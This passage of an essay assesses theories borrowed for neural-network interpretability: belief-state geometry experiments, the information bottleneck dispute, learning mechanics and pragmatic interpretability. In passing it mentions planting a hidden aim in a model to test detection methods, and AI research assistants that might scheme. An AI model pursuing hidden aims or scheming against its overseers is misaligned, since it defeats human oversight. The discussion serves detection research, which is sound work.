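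Piotrowski and colleagues' test with negative factors is better. When *x* exceeds 1/3, the process usually leaves its state, so evidence for a state now is evidence against it one step later, and the corrections alternate in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, so the theory predicted that a single head would fail and two would be enough, and both predictions held. The theory could therefore predict how many components the network needs as well as what it represents, and a general theorem about predictors could not have supplied that number. But the approximation fitted well only for part of the range of Mess3 settings, and they did not explain how the feed-forward step contributes to the computation.

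### Fitting a large world into a small network

Shai and colleagues conceded in 2024 that for natural language, or even a realistic board game, the belief simplex would have more dimensions than the residual stream. A joint belief about *N* independent parts with three states each takes 3ᴺ − 1 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each part take only 2*N* in total.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns a joint belief or separate ones. They ran five small processes in parallel and merged their outputs into a single token, one of 432, so that nothing in the data revealed the parts. A joint belief would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would vary in a total of 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, compared with the 135 that a joint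 belief would have needed. The result was similar in networks with 480 dimensions, which had room for the joint belief.

They then replaced some tokens at random. This noise makes beliefs about the parts depend on one another, so representing them separately reduces accuracy. The networks' representations still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, they later expanded as further training rewarded the extra accuracy. This suggests a bias toward representing the parts separately, but it leaves open how far natural text divides into such parts. In these experiments, as in Mess3, each part's belief corresponded exactly to its next-symbol probabilities, so the experiments test how a network arranges its predictions more than whether it tracks the future beyond the next symbol.

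In two of the five processes, the hidden state is a vector that need not be a list of probabilities, as in quantum theory. Simplex (2025) had already reported that networks learn quantum representations of their training data when those are the smallest available.

Real training data also come from many sources, and each document usually has a single source. Ray and colleagues imitated this by generating each sequence from one of two Mess3 processes with different settings. An optimal observer must work out which process is running and track its hidden state. The theory predicts one fractal for each process, which grows or shrinks as evidence accumulates for or against that process. A linear map recovered this geometry from a trained transformer with an *R*² of about 0.985. The beliefs have five dimensions here and the next-symbol probabilities only two, so the network was representing much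 more than its next prediction. However, the same regression on an untrained network with random parameters still gave an *R*² of about 0.45. Ray and colleagues also say that the geometry emerged most cleanly when they started training from small parameters, and that other representations could hold the same information in as few dimensions.

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended this work to agents that respond to each other's actions. None of the researchers works at Simplex, although two had contributed to its paper on factored representations. They proved that an observer can keep a separate belief about each agent without losing information, provided it sees everything the agents do and its initial beliefs about them are independent. Transformers trained on groups of three to five agents used almost exactly the number of dimensions that separate beliefs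 require. A joint belief would have needed 2.5 to 11 times as many.

When Ehrlich and colleagues left one agent's actions out of the data, much of the reduction in dimensions disappeared. The ideal belief grew from 8 dimensions to about 22, and the number of dimensions that trained networks used rose from 16 to 27 on average. This counts against simply extrapolating the reduction to natural text, where much of what shapes a conversation is never written down.

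### Do networks use their beliefs?

The founding experiment used only probes, so it did not show that the network uses its beliefs. Ehrlich and colleagues intervened by replacing a network's representation of its belief about one agent with the belief that a different sequence would have produced. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied. The researchers could not steer predictions this way for every process they tried.

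In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on ordinary language models that had not been trained on hidden Markov models. They gave six open models, with up to 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes on the later positions recovered the correct beliefs with a best *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more information about beliefs than the correct next-letter probabilities do.

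Balcells and colleagues then inserted a different belief at the last ten positions. In the final third of the layers, this shifted the model's predictions to match the inserted belief, sometimes as accurately as the unmodified model predicted its own sequence. Inserting a random belief did not shift them to those same predictions. This is the strongest evidence that the theory applies outside small networks trained for the purpose.

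Changing a belief usually changes the next-letter probabilities too, so the model might be using only those. Balcells and colleagues also changed beliefs in directions that leave the next-letter probabilities unchanged, and the change showed up in later layers. But they did not establish whether it affects predictions further ahead, which is the most important gap in the evidence. The models were also far from ideal observers. The main one typically predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five letters. Probes did surprisingly well on sequences with no long-range structure, though usually less well than on the real ones.

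### Natural text

Nobody knows the hidden process behind natural text. Any collection of token sequences could have come from some hidden Markov model if the model can have infinitely many states. The claim that language models track beliefs about such a process is therefore hard to refute until someone specifies the process.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) gets around this by adding a known variable to text. A language model wrote ordinary documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active direction changed to one of its neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the documents and probed it for the correct belief about which direction was active. The probe reached an *R*² of 0.49. But a second transformer, trained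 on text in which the direction could jump to any of the others, reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the fit did not depend on learning the ring. The average activations for the eight directions gave better evidence that the first transformer had learned it. Of 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one fitted those averages best, which was not the case for the second transformer.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026), with support from Simplex, attempted the harder task of finding belief states in a model of natural text without knowing what they are about. Levinson took 16,384 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, grouped those that pointed into similar subspaces, and looked for groups whose activity filled a simplex. The search produced 13 candidates, most of them triangles.

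Features can fill out a triangle without representing a mixture of states, for example if each one covers a different region. Levinson therefore tested whether position in the simplex predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did, both near the corners and in the interior. Three candidates passed near the corners and four passed in the interior. Two of these passed both tests, so five candidates passed at least one. None of three randomly assembled groups passed either test.

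Three random groups are too few to make this convincing. If passing were unrelated to whether a group was real, all five passes would still have fallen among the 13 candidates about 29% of the time. Two of the random groups were also much larger than any candidate, which gave their best single feature more chances to win.

Levinson also steered the model towards a corner and checked whether the text changed as the corner's label implied, which was the other main test. Eight candidates had labels clear enough to try. They scored from 0.118 to 0.419, while the random groups scored from 0.150 to 0.358. Only one candidate both passed a prediction test and had a positive steering score. It seems to concern grammatical person, with corners for the first, second and third person. However, an evaluator could not reliably recognise the second-person corner, and in the interior of the triangle the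 best single feature predicted better than the position did. The candidate with the strongest predictive result had labels too unclear for the steering test. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and argues that confirming them will require text in which researchers can check the hidden variable's value.

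## Is importing theories a good strategy for interpretability?

Neither theory has yet explained how a large language model handles ordinary text, but researchers have been applying both to neural networks for only a few years. Whether importing theories is a good strategy therefore also depends on how well an earlier imported theory worked and on what else these researchers could be working on.

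One reason for doubt is that people tend to pick the theory they already know, as Riechers did. In *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*, Becker-Kahn argues that mathematicians are prone to this because doing mathematics draws people towards the questions it can answer, so they can't simply apply it to whatever question they like. They may then describe networks fluently in a theory's vocabulary before anyone has shown that the vocabulary fits.

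### The information bottleneck

That happened with the information bottleneck, a theory from the 1990s about compressing data without losing what matters for a prediction. It uses mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. If *X* is a network's input, *Y* the correct label and *T* the activations of one layer, the ideal layer minimises

*I*(*X*; *T*) − *β I*(*T*; *Y*),

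where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth compared with a bit about the input. Such a layer keeps what helps to predict the label and discards the rest.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured how much information layers held about the input and the label while training small networks with 12 binary inputs and up to seven layers. Information about the label rose first, and then information about the input fell over a much longer phase. They attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent and believed that it largely explained why deep networks do not overfit. They had tested only toy networks, but they were convinced that their observations were general and expected even sharper transitions in larger networks.

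*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe et al., 2018) found that none of these claims held in general. The original networks used the tanh activation function, which flattens out at −1 and 1. The compression phase vanished when Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, but remained when they kept tanh and removed the randomness from training. Some networks generalised well without compressing, and others compressed while overfitting.

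They traced the compression to how tanh interacts with the measurement. In a network with continuous activations and no noise, the true mutual information between input and layer is generally infinite, so Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had sorted each activation into one of 30 bins. For a single neuron that computes tanh(*wx*), the bin number can carry at most log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. As *w* grows during training, the outputs spread over more bins and the measured information rises. Once *w* is very large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1 and lands in one of the two end bins, which leaves about 1 bit. The neuron still hasn't lost any information, because *x* can be recovered from its exact output.

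The argument since then has mostly been about measurement. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) quotes one response to Saxe and colleagues: "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Schwartz-Ziv's later defence, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), lists studies that found compression in networks with ReLU and in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) cites a meta-analysis showing that the choice of estimator profoundly affects the results.

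The best recent evidence for the theory comes from *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026). They used a different estimator and found the two phases in language models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, though not in one of 1 billion. Across 47 models, the ratio of information about the output to information about the input correlated with benchmark scores at 0.52. This is much more than anyone had shown in 2018, but it does not vindicate the original account. The new estimator also sorts activations into artificial categories, though with gradual rather than hard boundaries. When Conklin and colleagues took longer stretches of context into account, information about the output fell too, whereas under the theory a network should keep it. They suggest that this happens because the text before and after a given point is so similar. A correlation across models also cannot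 show that compression makes them generalise.

Defenders of importing can reply that the theory was precise enough for critics to test within a year, unlike most informal accounts of deep learning. That is a good answer for the 2017 claims, but the general idea has survived for eight more years, partly because its supporters can blame each failure on the estimator. Supporters of singular learning theory can do the same, since LLC estimates depend on the sampler's settings, as the comparison on Pythia-1B showed.

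Computational mechanics is less exposed to this problem. Shai and colleagues compared belief states with next-symbol probabilities, a test that could have contradicted the theory. Such tests are the best way to avoid using a theory's terms beyond what the evidence supports. Levinson tried similar comparisons on natural text, with far less clear results.

### Starting from training

Even a well-tested import may begin in the wrong place, because both imports start from an ideal learner or predictor rather than from the training process that produces real networks. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call for a theory of that process, which they name learning mechanics. Scientists often have to infer the equations that govern a system, but people write the equations for neural networks themselves and can record every parameter and activation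 during training. Simon and colleagues therefore think networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because anything about them is hidden.

They want the theory to start from first principles, make quantitative statements, and yield predictions that simple experiments can check. It should describe training, internal representations and final weights in one account, while leaving out most of the detail. It should also be intuitive, useful to engineers and explicit about where it breaks down. Neither import meets all these standards. Singular learning theory still needs a derivation from gradient descent, and computational mechanics explains little about weights.

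Learning mechanics already has a practical success, which grew out of mean-field theory, a method of statistical physics that replaces many interacting parts by one part in an average environment. Take a network with one hidden layer of *n* neurons,

*f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *aᵢ* ReLU(*wᵢ* · *x*).

During training, the neurons affect one another only through the network's total output. When *n* is very large, no single neuron changes that total noticeably, so a theorist can work out how a typical neuron develops in response to the total, then require that a population of such neurons produces the same total. This replaces millions of linked equations with one equation for the distribution of neurons.

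The factor in front of the sum affects how far the neurons move during training. If it is 1/√*n*, each neuron hardly needs to move for the output to change, and in the limit of infinite width the network's internal representations stay as they were at the start. If it is 1/*n*, the neurons have to move further, and the network learns features. Theorists studied the first case extensively before concluding that it left out feature learning, which they most wanted to explain.

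The same reasoning helps engineers choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Under the usual scaling, the best learning rate falls as a transformer gets wider, so a value that works for a narrow model is wrong for a wide one. Theorists write the learning rate as *η*₀ × width^*c* and choose *c* so that features would still form at infinite width. The best *η*₀ then stays nearly constant as width increases, so engineers can find it on a narrow model, which takes less compute to train, and reuse it on a wide one. Simon and colleagues concede that the theory does not fully explain why this works so well, because it concerns infinite width and does not establish how soon the best settings stabilise in real models.

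Neither import has changed everyday engineering as much as this has. But this success is a poor argument against borrowing, since mean-field theory came from physics. The theorists did well to replace the first version of their theory when it could not describe feature learning. Simon and colleagues do not see singular learning theory as a rival, because they think its supporters want the same fundamental theory of learning and are using different tools.

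The best defense of the imported theories is that knowing how a network trains does not reveal what it has learned. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and they list a theory of natural data among their open problems. Computational mechanics at least starts from the structure of the data and gives researchers something definite to look for inside a network. So the objection applies much more strongly to singular learning theory, which is meant to explain learning itself.

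PIRAMID, the statistical physics division that PrincInt launched in July 2026, tries to connect training, data and interpretability. Vaintrob, whose criticism of singular learning theory appeared earlier, leads its theory team. The team assumes that individual parameters are too irregular to reason about and that the overall loss leaves out too much detail, so it looks for laws at a level in between. A second team builds interpretability tools, and a third makes synthetic data for testing both the theory and the tools.

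One of PrincInt's models of data is percolation, in which random links join points into clusters. At a critical density of links, clusters of every size appear, forming a hierarchy somewhat like the broad and narrow categories in natural data. Since researchers know this structure in advance, they can check whether an interpretability tool recovers what a network has learned or only produces a plausible explanation. However, the check is useful only to the extent that the clusters resemble real data. When PIRAMID launched, it was still aiming for its first case study in which a statistic from the theory predicts and explains a change in a real model's abilities.

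### Working without a theory

Many interpretability researchers would rather not wait for any of these theories. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for pragmatic interpretability. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), they want researchers to choose proxy tasks where success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, and to judge progress by the results. For example, if the goal is to catch hidden aims in future AI systems, a team could train a hidden aim into a present-day model and see which methods find it. The team would not judge a method by how neatly it splits activations into features, because such measures have turned out to be weak evidence about what a model has learned.

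*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* responds that a good result on a proxy task is informative only if the method has found something that holds beyond the task. A method might find the planted aim by picking up traces of how the team planted it, and then miss an aim that arose naturally. The pragmatists need some way to rule this out, but this supports importing theories only weakly, because interventions and stress tests can also rule out alternative explanations. Imported theories also have not outperformed other methods by the pragmatists' criterion. Singular learning theory's largest practical result, the reweighting of a reward model's training data, was only comparable to the best published alternative.

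*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) implies that networks are much easier to read than most researchers had assumed. Early interpretability work found many neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones, and researchers trained sparse autoencoders to separate them. Cammarata argues that the field, himself included, misread the original evidence.

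Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went back to InceptionV1, the image model in which much of that evidence appeared. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after he made ordinary improvements to the architecture without changing the model's size or training data. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated concepts.

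In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Many apparent mixtures seem to arise when a neuron's job broadens during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

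If Cammarata is right, the information bottleneck misled its users. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby reasoned that very many different networks could perform equally well, and concluded that interpreting a single neuron was "practically meaningless". Some planned uses of the newer imported theories would also be less valuable. For example, Simplex's plan to test sparse autoencoders would matter less if researchers could read the neurons directly.

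The percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A more basic reply is that knowing what each neuron responds to does not show how billions of them will behave together in a new situation. Someone reading neurons one by one could easily miss a belief geometry spread across all the layers, like the one Shai and colleagues found. This shows that a theory still has something to explain, but Cammarata's approach already works on far larger models than those in the belief-state experiments, and it needs no assumptions about optimal prediction.

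### Is there enough time?

Resolution's launch statement says that no nonprofit working on the theory of alignment has yet affected how deep learning works in the most capable models, and it calls the challenges of doing so within two or three years immense. Hyperparameter transfer shows that theory can change how people train large models, but it was developed to make training more efficient, not to improve alignment.

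Even a successful theory might supply only part of what alignment needs. Resolution suggests that singular learning theory could show when to intervene in training to influence a model most, without showing which behaviour to aim for. In their parentheses experiment, Wang and Murfet could push models towards either rule, but they already knew which one they wanted. For a chatbot's values, somebody has to decide what good behaviour is and recognise it in situations too complicated for people to judge. Resolution hopes that research on supervising highly capable AI systems will show which behaviour to aim for.

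Becker-Kahn's conditions for a mathematical theory of interpretability make the timing look worse. He argues that such theories usually come from many experienced researchers working for many years. They have to make fairly definite bets early and stick with them for a while, which people on short grants can rarely do. The early work may also look remote from its purpose. Algebraic topology, which uses algebra to study shapes, begins with laborious details such as how to define the boundary of a triangle, and its power shows only later. Becker-Kahn therefore calls the project a bet on long timelines.

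He adds that networks have to be "natural" enough for mathematics to describe them, but he could not be sure that they were. There is now some evidence that they are. Simon and colleagues point out that scaling laws follow simple power laws and that different networks often learn similar representations, though how similar they appear depends on the measure.

Importing a finished theory saves some of the years that Becker-Kahn has in mind, and Resolution expects AI to save more. Its founders point out that coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025 and that AI has settled an old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. As AI produces research faster, the hard part becomes telling real progress from apparent progress. Resolution argues that theory helps because each idea must then pass both mathematical and experimental tests. It estimates that "a proof is worth a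 thousand experiments" and that even a rough proof is worth hundreds.

This is the best new argument for theory, but it overstates the value of proofs for imported theories. A proof catches mistakes in the reasoning but not a mismatch between the theorem and the network, which is where imports usually fail. The mathematics of the information bottleneck was sound, but people were misled by applying it to networks whose true mutual information was infinite. Likewise, Ji and colleagues found by experiment that the standard LLC sampler wrecks a billion-parameter model's predictions, which a proof that an estimate converges with unlimited data would not have revealed.

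Resolution accepts that its theories and proofs will describe simplified cases, so experiments can always add to them. It is also not confident that automated research will work in time, even if the AI systems doing it aren't scheming, because mistakes of research judgment can be very hard to catch. AI could still shorten the work a great deal, especially if it makes running experiments on large models as easy as producing new theorems.
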